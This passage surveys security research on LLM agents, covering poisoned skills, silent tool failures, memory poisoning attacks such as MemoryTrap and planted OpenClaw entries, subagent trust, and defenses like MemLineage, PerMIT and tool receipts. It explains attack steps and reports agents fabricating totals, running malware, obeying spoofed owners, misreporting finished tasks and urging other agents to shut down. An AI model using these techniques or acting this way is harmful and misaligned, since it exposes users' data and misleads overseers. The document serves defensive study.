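The main campaign ran under permissive settings, with nobody present to approve actions and almost no sandboxing. Wang and colleagues justify this by saying that people commonly run agents this way for unattended work. All the agents used the same model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, and another model might have refused more often. The total of 104 counts paths through the code, so several may result from the same missing check.

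Wang and colleagues call it a trust failure when an agent runs a skill's command, unless one of three conditions holds: something has validated the text for that operation, the user has consented to that class of use, or the text's origin is still on record where the harness decides whether to allow the operation. The 104 cases are failures in the sense that these checks were missing. One could argue that the agent still did nothing wrong, since skills exist to run commands. In the example the paper describes in detail, the user told OpenClaw to use the skill and follow its instructions, and the command only wrote a harmless test file. The cases do not measure how often a model would carry out a plainly criminal instruction.

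Tests with real skills suggest what the missing checks could lead to. The researchers installed 633 skills from public marketplaces and official collections on every compatible agent. In 743 of 2,963 trials, or 25.1 percent, material from the skill reached a sensitive function along one of the paths that TrustProbe had examined. Those skills were not necessarily malicious, and the figure shows only that ordinary skills regularly use these paths. The researchers then made small changes to 15 of the skills, often just replacing a web address with their own. One altered skill led the agent to download and run a script, another sent the researchers a full set of login credentials, and a third routed all of a bot's authentication traffic through their server. Because they chose these 15 for the purpose, the results don't show what share of skills someone could convert in this way.

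A stranger's text seems to have more power inside a skill than in the user's own message, since only 33 of the 104 attacks still worked as direct prompts. OpenClaw's code may explain why. Its standing instructions list the installed skills under a heading marked mandatory and tell the model to read the matching file and follow it. When the same text arrived as a message, the model mostly took a different route or used different arguments, without openly refusing. The true difference is probably smaller than these totals suggest, because the 104 texts had already succeeded as skills, some after several rounds of revision, and none were revised to work as prompts. Agents also behave differently from run to run, so some of the 104 might have failed on a second run even as skills.

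Eight agents had approval settings, but 31 of their 89 vulnerabilities remained exploitable. Nobody was there to grant permission, so these attacks would succeed even if the user refused every request. In nine cases the setting covered the action but the code never checked it. Kimi Code CLI accepted rules that forbade certain tools, then failed to load them at startup. In the other 22 cases the setting didn't apply to the action at all. OpenClaw asked before it ran commands but had no approval step for reading or writing files, which accounts for 19 of these 22. In the other seven agents, only 9 of 65 vulnerabilities remained exploitable, and three of those agents had none left. An approval layer can therefore work well if it covers every route to a sensitive action.

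The audit also found that some agents' harnesses relaxed their checks on material because it came from an installed skill. Qwen Code turned a skill's own list of permitted tools into rules for automatic approval. OpenClaw had a setting that let programs bundled with a skill run without the user's approval.

### Wrong answers from honest tools

A tool can also mislead an agent by accident. *Silent Failures in Agent-Tool Interaction* (2026), an audit of scientific tools, uses the term "silent failure" for a call that appears to succeed but returns information inadequate for the task, with no sign of the problem to the agent or the user.

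Such failures are common in real services. *Invariant-Aware Harness Enforcement to Protect LLM Agents from Silent API Failures* (Dip, Ouyang and Motlhabi, 2026) reports sending slightly mistaken queries to 15 public research databases through their APIs, the interfaces that other programs use to query them. Ten databases ignored at least one misnamed filter and returned the count for all records, with a status code that signals success. One count was 691 times too large. Six databases returned fewer records per page than requested, with no error, and three dropped a filter because its value contained a typo. These groups mostly overlap, and 11 of the 15 databases failed silently in at least one of these ways.

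Kraishan (2026), in *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures*, tested whether agents notice tool faults by introducing single faults into 24 multi-step tasks. The agents treated the result as a problem in 91.3 percent of trials when a tool returned an explicit error, and in 58.8 percent when it returned a plausible but wrong value, such as a number shifted by 20 to 60 percent or a list with an item missing. They also reported problems in 26.8 percent of trials in which the tool had worked correctly, so some of the apparent detections were probably luck. Telling two of the models in the prompt to check every result made no difference. Earlier work by Sun and colleagues, which Kraishan reviews, found that a short warning did help when a model only had to judge a single output, so a warning may have less effect during a longer task.

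How an agent responds to a failed tool depends heavily on what the tool returns. Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford (2026), in *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate*, made tools fail at the same point in the same tasks and varied only what they returned. The agents stated a wrong or unsupported answer as fact in 35.2 percent of runs after incomplete data, 19.8 percent after an empty result and 16.0 percent after a message that the data was unavailable. In one run, a tool returned only half the rows of a sales table, and the agent reported their sum of $32,000 as the total revenue, which was really $48,750. The researchers call this fabrication, though the agent added correctly and its only mistake was to assume that the table was complete.

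That also makes the mistake hard to catch afterward. Kaynar and colleagues added a second, stronger model and a set of automatic checks that compared the agent's answer with what the tools had returned. Across all nine types of fault in their main experiment, wrong answers of this kind fell from 17.3 to 10.8 percent. With incomplete data they fell only from 38.3 to 32.1 percent, because a total computed from half the rows agrees with those rows. An instruction never to invent values did not help in these cases, because the agents did not detect that anything was missing.

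Old data poses a similar problem. A price or an account balance that was correct when a tool stored it last week may be wrong today. Kraishan mentions stale values as a hazard, but none of these experiments tested them. Stale values may well be harder to notice than corrupted ones, since they were once true and look normal.

Agents can pass on a wrong tool result even after a check has flagged it. Dip and colleagues gave agents a catalog service that sometimes ignored part of a request, and without safeguards the agents reported a wrong count in 74.0 percent of the faulty runs. A second model, given evidence that a count could not be right, flagged 82.4 percent of the faulty runs, but the agent still gave the user that count in 77.4 percent of the flagged runs. With a plain warning, 70.1 percent of answers were still wrong. Telling the agents that they could answer "cannot be determined"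 reduced this to 18.2 percent, although the rate for individual models ranged from 0 to 59 percent.

What worked reliably was to take the decision away from the model. The harness tested each count with extra queries to the same service. Suppose a firm has 400 unpaid invoices, and the agent asks how many of them are from Germany. The number from Germany plus the number from elsewhere should equal 400. If the service ignores the country, it returns 400 both times, and the sum is 800. In general, for a filter F whose last condition is C, and for F′, the same filter without C, the counts must satisfy

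N(F) + N(F′ and not C) = N(F′).

When a count failed this test twice, the harness withheld it from the agent. Wrong answers fell to 1.7 percent across seven open models, and from 70.2 to 0.5 percent across three versions of GPT-5.6. The agents mostly avoided error by giving no count at all, so the number of correct answers didn't rise much. The method also depends on knowing a rule that correct answers must obey. On nine real databases, wrong answers fell from 89.8 to 21.3 percent. A simpler check that each parameter appeared in the service's published list did just as well.

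### Marketplaces, signatures and scanners

Tools and skills arguably need only the treatment that app stores and software registries have given untrustworthy programs for years. A marketplace would verify publishers' identities, scan their submissions and remove anything harmful. Known malicious skills are also fairly few. Wang and colleagues cite a study by Liu and colleagues that identified 157 in circulation, and *MalTool* cites related work by the same group as evidence that malicious tools are rare. By comparison, the marketplace SkillsMP listed more than 934,000 tools within months of its launch.

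Digital signatures solve part of the problem. A publisher signs a package with a secret key, and anyone can then verify that the package came from the holder of that key and that nobody has altered it since. This stops an outsider from substituting a different package. Signatures also let a firm restrict its agents to publishers it knows, and let a marketplace trace everything a bad publisher has released. But a signature doesn't show what a tool will do. A dishonest publisher can sign a harmful version, and a signature on a package does not cover a remote service that the package calls.

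Scanners examine what a tool will do, with mixed success. *MalTool* tested six of them on its malicious tools and on benign tools from 1,147 public code repositories. VirusTotal combines many antivirus programs. Bandit and Semgrep look for risky patterns in code, and the other three are built for agent tools and use language models to examine them. The table averages the results over the 13 harmful behaviors. The combined scanner flags a tool if any of the six does.

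| Scanner | Purpose-built malicious tools missed | Altered real tools missed | Honest repositories flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| VirusTotal | 100% | over 99% | 0% |
| Bandit | 41% | 14% | 63% |
| Semgrep | 99% | 57% | 17% |
| Tencent A.I.G | 59% | 63% | 38% |
| Cisco MCP Scanner | 70% | 63% | under 1% |
| AntGroup MCPScan | 85% | 63% | 36% |
| All six combined | 26% | 8% | 66% |

The combined scanner misses few of the altered tools, partly because it flags most of the tools it scans. At these rates, in a marketplace with 10,000 tools, 10 of them malicious, it would catch about nine of the 10 and also flag more than 6,500 honest ones. Somebody would have to examine every flagged tool, and when two of the researchers inspected 200 flagged tools from the honest set, they found nothing malicious. Cisco's scanner raises few false alarms and did well on certain behaviors. It missed only 5 percent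 of the purpose-built tools that sent the user's data to an outside address, but it missed every tool that planted false records in a database. A marketplace could reasonably use such a scanner to catch some kinds of attack, as long as nobody takes a clean result as proof that a tool is safe.

Skills are also hard to scan because the harm may be in ordinary prose. Wang and colleagues audited 11 agents, and only two scanned skills at installation. OpenClaw's scanner skipped the SKILL.md file, and Hermes Agent's only searched the text for suspicious patterns. Even a much better scanner would struggle with many of the 15 altered skills, which differed from the originals mainly in a web address, because it would have to know which address was correct.

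None of these measures would catch a legitimate tool that returns a wrong answer. The databases that Dip and colleagues tested include ones run by major scientific institutions, and any marketplace would approve them. If an agent queries one of them for human records but gets the filter name slightly wrong, it may receive the count for every species.

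## Memory: saved text that returns as the agent's own knowledge

A language model keeps nothing from one session to the next. When an agent seems to remember a project, the agent or its harness saved some text earlier, and the harness has put that text back into the context window. This saved text is the agent's memory, which the agent or its harness wrote for later use, unlike a web page or company document that other people wrote for their own purposes. An agent's memory and other people's documents may sit in the same database and come back through the same search, but the agent has different reasons to rely on each.

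### Kinds of memory

*Your Agent, Their Asset* (Wang, Tu and colleagues, 2026) describes how OpenClaw, a personal agent that runs on its owner's computer, keeps several kinds of memory in plain text files. MEMORY.md holds saved notes, such as facts the agent has learned and its owner's habits. USER.md is a profile of the owner. AGENTS.md contains operating rules, and two more files describe the agent's persona and values. OpenClaw loads all of them at the start of every session, and both the agent and its owner can edit them. Because a plain text file doesn't record which of the two wrote a given line, a rule in AGENTS.md may not have come from the owner.

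The summary a harness makes when the context window fills up is also memory, although it may last only for the rest of the task. After this compaction, a customer's claim that was in a message marked as tool output may be one sentence in the summary, next to the user's decisions and the agent's own findings.

Some memories are too large to load whole, so the harness searches them. *PerMIT* (Jiang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) tested two systems that do this. One cuts past conversations into 512-character pieces and retrieves the eight that best match the current request. The other uses a language model to extract short facts and retrieves ten of them. Either method can separate a claim from the line that identifies who made it.

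### One false sentence

Suppose the customer falsely claims in the issue about the invoices that the firm's support team collects debugging exports at a certain web address. The address belongs to the customer.

1. **Writing.** The agent fixes the rounding bug and saves what it learned. One line of its notes now reads "Debugging exports go to support at" followed by the address. The customer's claim has become a plain statement.
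2. **Storage.** The harness adds the line to the notes file. The line above it, about where the code rounds prices, is something the agent confirmed by running tests. The two lines look equally reliable.
3. **Retrieval.** Three weeks later a new session loads the file. The issue is not in the context window, and the model has no recollection of having written the note.
4. **Action.** The programmer asks the agent to send support the export for a different bug. The agent finds the address in its notes and uploads customer records to it.

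As with the restaurant order, a guardrail that compared the action with the request would probably approve the action. The agent lost the source at the first step, when it rewrote the claim without naming its author, and no later step could recover it.

Ouyang and Hou (2026) built a two-session test of this kind in *Memlineage*. In the first session, an agent saved a summary of an outside vendor's document to memory. In the second, it retrieved only that summary before proposing an email. When the test was run with live models and no protection, GPT-5.3 Codex sent the attacker's email in 5 of 20 trials and GPT-5.4 mini in 2 of 10, while GPT-5.2 never sent it. The trials are too few for precise rates, but they show that planted text can still cause an action after being summarized.

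Such an entry does not seem to become harmless with time. Trojan Hippo, a benchmark by Das and colleagues, plants text through an incoming email and triggers it when the user later raises a sensitive topic such as taxes or health. Jiang and colleagues report that attacks on undefended agents succeeded as often after 100 unrelated sessions as immediately.

### Honest notes that are wrong

A note can be wrong without an attacker's involvement. The note about the "scratch" folder was true when the agent wrote it but later went out of date. A summary can also be wrong from the start. If the programmer said the agent could empty the folder this week, and the agent left out "this week" when it saved the note, a temporary permission has become permanent.

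Hostile and honest errors need different checks. A record of the source would expose the false support address, since a customer has no authority to decide where the firm sends its data. It would not catch the error in the folder note, because the agent looked there itself and correctly reported what it found. To catch that error, the agent has to check the folder again just before emptying it. Corrections can also fail. Claude Code loads only the first part of its notes file, so if the agent added a correction at the end of a long file, the next session could load the old statement without the new one.

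Almost all the experiments on agent memory test hostile entries, so they give little idea of how often notes saved in good faith mislead agents. That may well be the more common problem for users who aren't under attack.

### What planted memories did to OpenClaw

In April 2026, Wang, Tu and colleagues published tests of OpenClaw connected to real software. The agent ran on a Mac Mini and could access a Gmail account and the local files. It could also issue refunds through the payment service Stripe, which the researchers kept in test mode. They divided the agent's saved state into three parts. Knowledge, stored in MEMORY.md, is what the agent takes to be true. Identity covers who the agent and its owner are, whom the agent trusts and how it should behave. Capability is what the agent can do, in practice its installed skills.

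The researchers chose 12 harmful outcomes. Some leaked private data, such as login credentials or a passport scan, and others were hard to undo, such as refunding all recent charges or deleting the agent's workspace. They tested each outcome with no planted material and with each part of the saved state poisoned separately. This made 88 cases per model, and they ran each case five times. In most cases they planted the material in one session and triggered it in another with an ordinary-sounding request. An attack counted as a success only if the agent carried out the harmful action without first asking for confirmation.

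| Part of the saved state poisoned | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.4 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10.0% | 25.0% | 26.7% | 36.7% |
| Knowledge | 44.2% | 80.8% | 89.2% | 83.3% |
| Identity | 33.1% | 63.1% | 85.4% | 75.4% |
| Capability | 55.4% | 57.7% | 88.5% | 71.5% |

The average success rate rose from 24.6 percent to between 64 and 74 percent. The researchers conclude that the weakness lies in the agent's architecture rather than in any particular model. The rate rose for all four models, which supports this conclusion, but the choice of model also matters, since Opus 4.6 did much better than the others on knowledge and identity.

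The figures are better evidence of what a planted entry does than of how easily a stranger could plant one. For knowledge and identity, the researchers planted the entries by directly asking the agent to save them, and an agent has good reason to save what its owner asks it to. An outsider would first have to get the model to accept an instruction or a false claim from an email or a web page. When the researchers wrote the false facts into MEMORY.md themselves, the harmful action followed in 90.8 percent of cases on average, compared with about 70 percent when they put the same kind of material into the current conversation. The gap was largest for Opus 4.6, at 80 percent from memory and 40 percent from the conversation, and almost absent for GPT-5.4. At least some models seem to give a statement more weight because it comes from their saved notes.

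### Why a trusted address is hard to check

Two of the OpenClaw cases show how a planted fact differs from a planted address. In the first, the attacker saved a note that the owner regularly issued a batch of refunds. When a later message asked for "the usual refund pass", the agent refunded the charges without asking. In the second, the attacker entered a web address in the owner's profile as the owner's backup location. When later asked to sync its settings to the backup location, the agent uploaded its credentials to that address.

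The agent could have checked the refund habit against Stripe's records, which would have shown no such refunds. It had no similar way to check the address, because a backup location is whatever the owner chooses and no outside record can show that the choice is wrong. The agent still treated the credentials as sensitive, but it assumed its owner had approved the destination. Only the owner, or a reliable record of who entered the address, could have confirmed whether the owner had chosen it. However, the planted identity entries did not succeed more often than the planted facts, so the difficulty of checking an address matters most to someone designing a defense.

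Wang, Tu and colleagues tried several defenses. The best was a checklist that told the agent, among other things, to trace each consequential action to a clear instruction from the owner and to confirm anything that rested only on stored notes. With Sonnet 4.5, loading the checklist at the start of each session cut the success rate of knowledge attacks from 89.2 to 17.5 percent and that of identity attacks from 85.4 to 9.2 percent. But when the researchers installed it as a skill and let the agent decide when to use it, the rates were still 71.7 and 76.2 percent.

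Another defense told the agent to show its owner any lasting change to its files and wait for approval. The share of malicious entries that the agent saved fell from 87 to 5 percent, but the share of legitimate ones fell from 100 percent to 13.2 percent or less, depending on the model. The researchers say this effectively freezes the agent's ability to learn. That may be an overstatement, since the owner could still approve legitimate changes. But the agent may then have to ask about every new preference or contact, and owners who get too many questions tend to stop reading them.

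### MemoryTrap

The OpenClaw tests began with someone asking the agent to save a false entry. Cisco's security researchers found a way to change Claude Code's memory without asking the agent to write anything. They named the method MemoryTrap, according to OWASP's *Memory Is a Feature. It Is Also an Attack Surface*.

1. A user asks Claude Code to set up a software project from an untrusted source. The agent offers to install the packages the project needs, and the user agrees.
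2. The package manager, npm, lets a package run a script of its own during installation. The script runs with all the user's rights.
3. The script overwrites the MEMORY.md file of every project on the machine. It also changes Claude Code's global settings so that a command runs before each of the user's messages and adds its output to the context window.
4. The script edits the user's shell configuration, so that automatic memory comes back on each time the user starts Claude Code, even if the user had turned it off.

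In the version Cisco tested, the harness put the first 200 lines of memory into the system prompt, where the developers' instructions go, so the model received the attacker's text with the highest authority available. The researchers first planted a harmless order to begin every answer with a certain phrase, and the agent obeyed each time. They then planted bad security advice presented as the project's rules. When asked where to keep a secret key, the agent recommended a source file that the user would share with everyone who had access to the code, and gave no warning.

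Since version 2.1.50, Claude Code no longer puts user memories in the system prompt. This gives a planted note less authority, but it doesn't establish who wrote the note or stop a script from changing the file. Anthropic told Cisco that it considers the user's account on the machine fully trusted and that, by design, scripts running under that account may change settings and memories. It also said that users are responsible for vetting what they install.

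There is a good argument for this position, since a script with all the user's rights could steal the secret key directly, and no rule about memory would prevent that. But the altered notes remain after the user deletes the project and its packages, and the assistant they have come to rely on then gives them harmful advice. In Help Net Security's *Agentic AI memory attacks spread across sessions and users* (2026), Idan Habler, one of the Cisco researchers, argues that firms should govern agent memory as strictly as they govern secrets and identities.

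### MemLineage: recording what an entry came from

MemLineage (Ouyang and Hou, May 2026) is designed to keep the information that the agent lost when it wrote its note about the support address. Each memory entry records who wrote it, when, its trust level and its parents, meaning the earlier entries that were in the context window when the agent wrote it. The writer signs the entry with a secret key, so nobody without that key can change these details unnoticed. The system also logs every entry so that later deletions are detectable.

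The trust level T runs from 0 for trusted material, such as the user's own messages, to 3 for outside material, such as a web page. Each link from a parent p to a new entry c has a weight w(p, c) between 0 and 1, an estimate of how far the parent influenced the entry. The new entry takes the worst level among the parents whose weight is above a threshold τ:

T(c) = max T(p), over all parents p with w(p, c) > τ.

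A summary of the customer's issue would therefore have level 3, and so would a summary of that summary. Before a sensitive action such as a payment or an email, a gate looks up the entries that supplied the action's details. If any of them can be traced to outside material, the gate can refuse the action or ask the user. It can also replace the suspect detail with one from a source that has authority over it, such as the account number on a genuine bill. The agent may still use the same entry to answer a harmless question.

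Ouyang and Hou prove that an untrusted label reaches every descendant as long as each link along the path has a weight above the threshold. Whether that condition holds depends on how the system estimates the weights. The simplest method gives every parent a weight of 1, which never drops a label but marks many entries as untrusted because of material that hardly influenced them. A second method uses another language model to estimate the influence, and its estimates may fall with each round of summarizing. If the weights start at 0.9 and shrink by a factor of 0.7 each time, the fifth is about 0.22. With a threshold of 0.3, the label is passed on through four summaries and dropped at the fifth.

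By default, an entry is trusted when no parent is above the threshold. An entry with no recorded parents therefore passes the gate, and this let an attack through in the researchers' own tests. A stricter setting blocks sensitive actions based on entries without parents, but it also blocks a user's directly saved reminder to send an email. The guarantee also assumes that attackers cannot alter the harness or obtain the signing keys.

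The main results come from a scripted simulation without a language model. Signatures alone stopped one of three kinds of memory attack, and MemLineage stopped all three. The simulation confirms that the mechanism works as designed, but it doesn't measure a success rate. In the live two-session trials, the attacker's email was never sent under MemLineage. In six banking tasks with an agent deliberately set up to trust tool output, successful attacks fell from six to none, and the agent completed two to four of the tasks, depending on how the gate responded. The bookkeeping is fast, taking about 0.2 milliseconds to write an entry and 0.7 to verify and label eight, but the second method of estimating weights adds a language model call for every entry.

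### PerMIT: confirming exact values

PerMIT, from October 2026, hides untrusted memory from the planning model, so it doesn't need to estimate that memory's influence. Only text the user typed and values someone has confirmed count as trusted. Web pages, emails, tool results and text the user pasted in are untrusted. When the planning model looks for something in untrusted memory, a second model with no tools reads the memory, and the planning model receives only a handle, a label that stands for the result without revealing it. It receives a handle even if the search found nothing.

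Jiang and colleagues illustrate this with a user who asks the agent to email a dentist's number to their sister. An earlier web search has left both the number and a planted instruction in memory. The planning model requests the number, receives a handle, and calls the email tool with the sister's address, which the user typed, as the recipient and the handle as the message. The harness then stops at a confirmation gate and displays the exact text behind the handle, its source and the user's original request. If the text is the planted instruction, the user rejects it and no email goes out; otherwise, the email contains exactly the number the user saw. In the invoice example, the gate would show the programmer the support address and that it came from a tool's output.

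The researchers prove two properties and have checked the core of both proofs with Lean, a program that verifies mathematical arguments. The first is that every value reaching a sensitive tool was typed by the user or approved by someone, character for character, for that tool. The second is that the planning model does the same things in any two runs that differ only in untrusted memory, provided the harness displays the same things and receives the same decisions in both. The two runs must also have the same user messages, starting state and random choices. Hidden text can therefore influence the plan only through what appears on the screen.

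These proofs assume that the harness labels sources correctly, that the display is accurate and that the person at the gate decides well. They also leave a gap, because an approval covers a value and a tool, but not a purpose, a date or the other values in the same call. If the programmer approved an outside accountant's address for the email tool one day and a list of customers for the same tool on another, the agent could later send the list to the accountant without asking, although nobody had checked that combination.

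On the Trojan Hippo benchmark, up to 80 percent of attacks on undefended agents succeeded, depending on the model and the type of memory. With PerMIT, none succeeded when a language model made the gate's decisions. However, at most 10 percent succeeded even when the gate approved everything, partly because the reading model often returned nothing harmful. The zero success rate is therefore weak evidence that the gate's decisions were good, and the benchmark has only 20 test cases for each type of memory.

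PerMIT's main drawback is the confirmations it requires. In harmless tests on four main models, the gate had to make about one decision per task, and the language models making those decisions wrongly rejected between 8 and 32 percent of the requests. Jiang and colleagues did not measure how long people would take or how carefully they would read. The effect on ordinary work varied. GPT-5.4 scored 99 percent on average with an unprotected searchable memory and 83 percent when it acted as its own gatekeeper under PerMIT, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 rose from 86 to 93 percent, perhaps because PerMIT's reading model searched the memory better. To reduce the number of confirmations, the researchers propose that users share approvals. In a simulated community of 120 users, this saved each user 38 percent of the required approvals, but it means relying on strangers' judgment.

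### Whether an agent can rely on its own notes

These precautions may seem excessive for notes the agent wrote itself, since a user who relies on its judgment in the present session could also rely on the judgment it showed last month. People use their own notebooks this way, and an agent that rechecked every note would lose most of the benefit of keeping them.

But a note the agent wrote may repeat someone else's claim. The agent wrote the line about the support address, for example, but the claim came from the customer. A person rereading the line might remember that, whereas the agent starts each session with only the line. Someone else may also have written the note, as MemoryTrap showed. Signatures can solve that second problem. In the MemLineage simulation, they stopped entries from an unknown writer but failed when the agent itself had saved the attacker's material under a valid signature.

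PerMIT shows the condition an agent would have to meet for the objection to succeed. Its planning model can freely reread its own notes because it has never seen unapproved outside text and so cannot have copied any into them. Even then, a note does not authorize a sensitive action, and an address in it must still match one that the user typed or confirmed. Most agents do not meet this condition, because the model that writes the notes has usually just read web pages, emails or customers' issues in the same context window. An agent that did meet it could still empty the "scratch" folder, because its note about the folder recorded its own observation from before the accounts department started using the folder.

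## Subagents: requests obeyed and reports believed

When an agent delegates part of a task to a subagent, the subagent obeys the request, usually without knowing where its contents came from. The agent then believes the subagent's report, usually without having seen the work. Either kind of trust can fail without the other. In the invoice example, the agent asks a subagent to find every place where the code rounds a price. If the request includes a command from the customer's issue, the subagent may run it with whatever access it inherited from the agent. If the subagent reports two places but never opened the file that contains a third, some invoices will still be wrong after the fix.

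*A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) describes the usual arrangement as a hierarchy in which subagents carry out instructions without verifying them independently. This is reasonable up to a point, since a subagent is there to take work off the calling agent and normally knows less about what the user wants. It may also be unable to tell the calling agent from a person. *The Pushback Paradox* (2026) notes that language models in such systems instruct each other through the same user role that a human has. That role outranks tool output, so a command from a web page gains authority when the calling agent copies it into a request.

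### One command by three routes

Lupinacci, Pironti and colleagues (2025), in *The Dark Side of LLMs*, tested whether a model's response to a harmful command depends on how the command arrives. The command installed software that gave an attacker remote control of the computer. The researchers delivered it in three ways:

- **Direct prompt.** They gave the command as text to an agent that could use a terminal.
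- **Retrieved document.** They hid it in a document, in tiny white letters on a white background, and the agent retrieved it while answering an ordinary question.
- **Another agent.** An agent that answered questions about documents retrieved the hidden text and passed the command to another agent, which had the terminal.

Two versions of the paper give very different results. The table shows how many models ran the malware.

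| Route | Earlier version, 17 models | Later version, 18 models |
|---|---|---|
| Direct prompt | 7 (41.2%) | 17 (94.4%) |
| Retrieved document | 9 (52.9%) | 15 (83.3%) |
| Another agent | 14 (82.4%) | 18 (100%) |

Both versions conclude that models which refuse a direct command will run the same command for another agent. In the earlier version, at least six models did this, including GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and Claude 4 Opus. Gemini 2.5 Flash refused the malware from another agent but ran it when it came from a direct prompt or a retrieved document. The earlier version also gives two different counts of the models vulnerable to the direct prompt, seven in one place and six in another. In the later version, 17 of the 18 models obeyed the direct prompt, so only one could have refused it and then obeyed another agent. Retrieved documents were more effective than direct prompts in the earlier version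 but were the least effective route in the later one.

The rates probably rose because the researchers tried more prompts. The later version used six and counted a model as vulnerable if any of them worked. This raises the rate on every route, and once nearly all models fail, the rates can hardly differ between routes. Comparing the routes on a single prompt is fairer. One of the six prompts worked on all 18 models when it came from another agent. It worked in 85.2 percent of tests across the three routes, so it worked in about 78 percent of tests on the other two. The gap between 78 and 100 percent is much smaller than the earlier one between 41 and 82 percent, and it may be somewhat inflated because this prompt was the most successful one on the agent route.

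Lupinacci and colleagues argue that only trust between agents can explain the difference, because each agent had the same internal structure on every route. But the agents' instructions differed. In the direct tests, as the earlier version describes them, the researchers asked the agent to assess whether the text was malicious and to run the command only if it seemed safe. They did not ask this of the agent that received the command from another agent. Its three-sentence standing instructions described it as a technical assistant that other agents invoke for specific operations, and told it to work efficiently and securely. Its whole job was to execute what it was sent, and it never saw the suspicious document.

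The experiment therefore shows that such a system will run the malware, but it can't show whether the model does so because it trusts other agents or because the design requires it to obey. A cleaner test would keep the called agent and its instructions fixed, and change only whether the message appeared to come from a person or an agent. If the models trust other agents too much, their developers have to retrain them, but if the role is the problem, whoever builds the system can narrow the role or pass on the source of a command along with the command.

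All the models in the earlier version date from 2025 or before, and newer ones resist planted instructions in tool output much better. It's unclear how much this helps a subagent, because the request doesn't reach it as tool output. This resistance may help more earlier, by stopping the calling agent from passing the command on.

### Mistaken identity

To be more selective, a subagent would need to know who sent each request. In *Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, February 2026), twenty researchers spent two weeks trying to mislead a small group of OpenClaw agents. The agents ran on Claude Opus 4.6 or Kimi K2.5 and had email accounts, shared Discord channels and unrestricted command-line access. OpenClaw's security advice is not to let several people use one agent in this way. The study documents individual cases and gives no failure rates.

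In one case, a researcher changed their Discord display name to match that of the owner of an agent called Ash. This failed in a channel where Ash had already dealt with the researcher, because Ash noticed that the account's permanent ID had not changed. The researcher then opened a new private channel under the same false name. With no record there of the earlier exchange, Ash accepted the name, deleted its own memory and configuration files on request, and handed over administrative control. Putting the owner's permanent ID in Ash's standing instructions would have helped, but only on Discord.

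An agent can also mistake its own messages for another agent's. When Ash contacted a second agent, Flux, on Discord, Flux read its own earlier messages as coming from another copy of itself. It began posting its source code publicly to compare with the supposed copy, and took about six minutes to resolve the confusion.

*Security Considerations for Multi-agent Systems* (2026) points out that attribution between agents tends to depend on what they report about themselves, without cryptographic proof. It describes an attack in which planted instructions make a compromised agent label its messages as coming from a security auditor. The interface then displays them with the auditor's styling and trust badge, and users follow the advice.

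Labels also influence which subagent gets which job. *Trust the Brand, Lose Control* (Mao, Qian and colleagues, 2026) introduces TrustFork, a benchmark in which a calling agent works with four subagents. One has a risky goal, such as following a planted attack or ignoring a danger, and the other three serve the user. The researchers could change the model name or family that each subagent displayed without changing the model behind it. When they swapped the family labels, calling agents obtained the risky subagent's response nearly three times as often. In one run, a user wanted to free disk space with an installed cleaning tool that in fact deleted every cache directory. The calling agent chose an outside model labelled as part of its own family to run the tool, while the real family member only inspected the script.

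Reliable identities would prevent these mistakes, but a genuine sender can still pass on a stranger's instructions. Another researcher in *Agents of Chaos* persuaded Ash to save a link to a set of rules for the Discord server, which the researcher could edit at any time. The researcher later edited the rules to direct Ash to make other agents shut down. Ash refused about half the time at first, but complied every time once the researcher had reworded the text. It then sent Flux a manipulative email from its own account and, without being asked, shared the link with another agent. Flux could have verified that the email came from Ash without learning whose idea it was.

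### What a report leaves out

A subagent's report leaves out most of what the calling agent would need to judge it, including the files the subagent did not open, the searches that failed and the sources of its claims. Even a list can be incomplete without showing it. In *Agents of Chaos*, a researcher asked an agent called Jarvis for all the emails from a 12-hour period, and Jarvis returned six. When the researcher asked it to cross-check, it returned 18.

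Reports that a task is finished can also be false. Someone who wasn't Ash's owner asked it to delete an email containing a secret. Ash had no tool for deleting emails, so it reset its local email program and reported that the secret was gone. The email was still in the mailbox on the provider's website, where the owner found it, but the reset had cut off Ash's own access to email. In a different test, Ash was asked to monitor a file. It started two background programs that would run forever and announced that setup was complete. In both cases, Ash described what it had done as what the person wanted.

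These agents were reporting to people, who could look at the mailbox or the running programs. A calling agent often has only the report. How much that report should raise its confidence depends on how often a subagent reports success after failing. If a is the probability of such a report when the task succeeded, and b the probability when it failed, then

odds of success after the report = odds before × a/b.

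Shapira and colleagues did not measure b. A rough substitute is the rate of about 35 percent that Kaynar and colleagues found for wrong or unsupported answers after incomplete data. Suppose subagents complete 70 percent of their tasks, and report success after 95 percent of the completed tasks and 35 percent of the failures. A report of success then raises the probability that the task was completed from 70 to 86 percent, and about one such report in seven is false. If a task depends on ten of these reports and their errors are independent, the chance that all ten are true is 23 percent.

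### Tool receipts

The harness runs the tool calls, so it can check parts of a report without relying on the model's account. *Tool Receipts, Not Zero-Knowledge Proofs*, a paper from March 2026, proposes a way to do this.

1. After each tool call, the harness writes a receipt with the tool's name, the time, the number of results, hashes of the input and output, and key facts such as senders or prices. It signs the receipt with a secret key that the model never sees.
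2. The model receives the tool's output and the receipt's ID. In its answer, it labels each claim as something it read directly, an inference, or one of several other types, and cites the receipt behind the claim.
3. A checking program compares the claims with the receipts. If the model cites a receipt that doesn't exist, it has invented the call. If it mentions five emails and the receipt records three, it has misstated the result.

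The paper tests this on 1,800 scripted answers, 1,200 of them with a deliberate error. The method caught 94.2 percent of invented tool calls, 91.3 percent of false claims that a search had found nothing, and 82.3 percent of inferences presented as facts. It wrongly flagged 4 percent of the correct answers and added less than 15 milliseconds to each response. The paper reports an overall detection rate of 91 percent, which is hard to reconcile with the average of about 87 percent across its six types of error. Real errors may be subtler than the scripted ones.

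The signature also has a gap. The paper claims that it protects the number of results, but the published formula covers only the receipt's ID, the tool's name, the time and the two hashes. Someone who could edit stored receipts might change the count or the key facts unnoticed, unless the checking program recalculated them from the original output. The model can't edit the receipts, so the gap matters mainly if an attacker gains access to the harness's files.

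Receipts would be useful for subagents, because they record calls that a report leaves out. The harness could show that the subagent searched only one folder of the invoice project before it reported two places. But a receipt doesn't show that the search was sufficient, and according to the paper, the method can't detect wrong tool output, faulty reasoning or a subtly misleading paraphrase. Ash's report that the secret was deleted might well have passed, since Ash did reset the email program and a receipt would have confirmed it. Ash's mistake was to infer that the reset had deleted the email.

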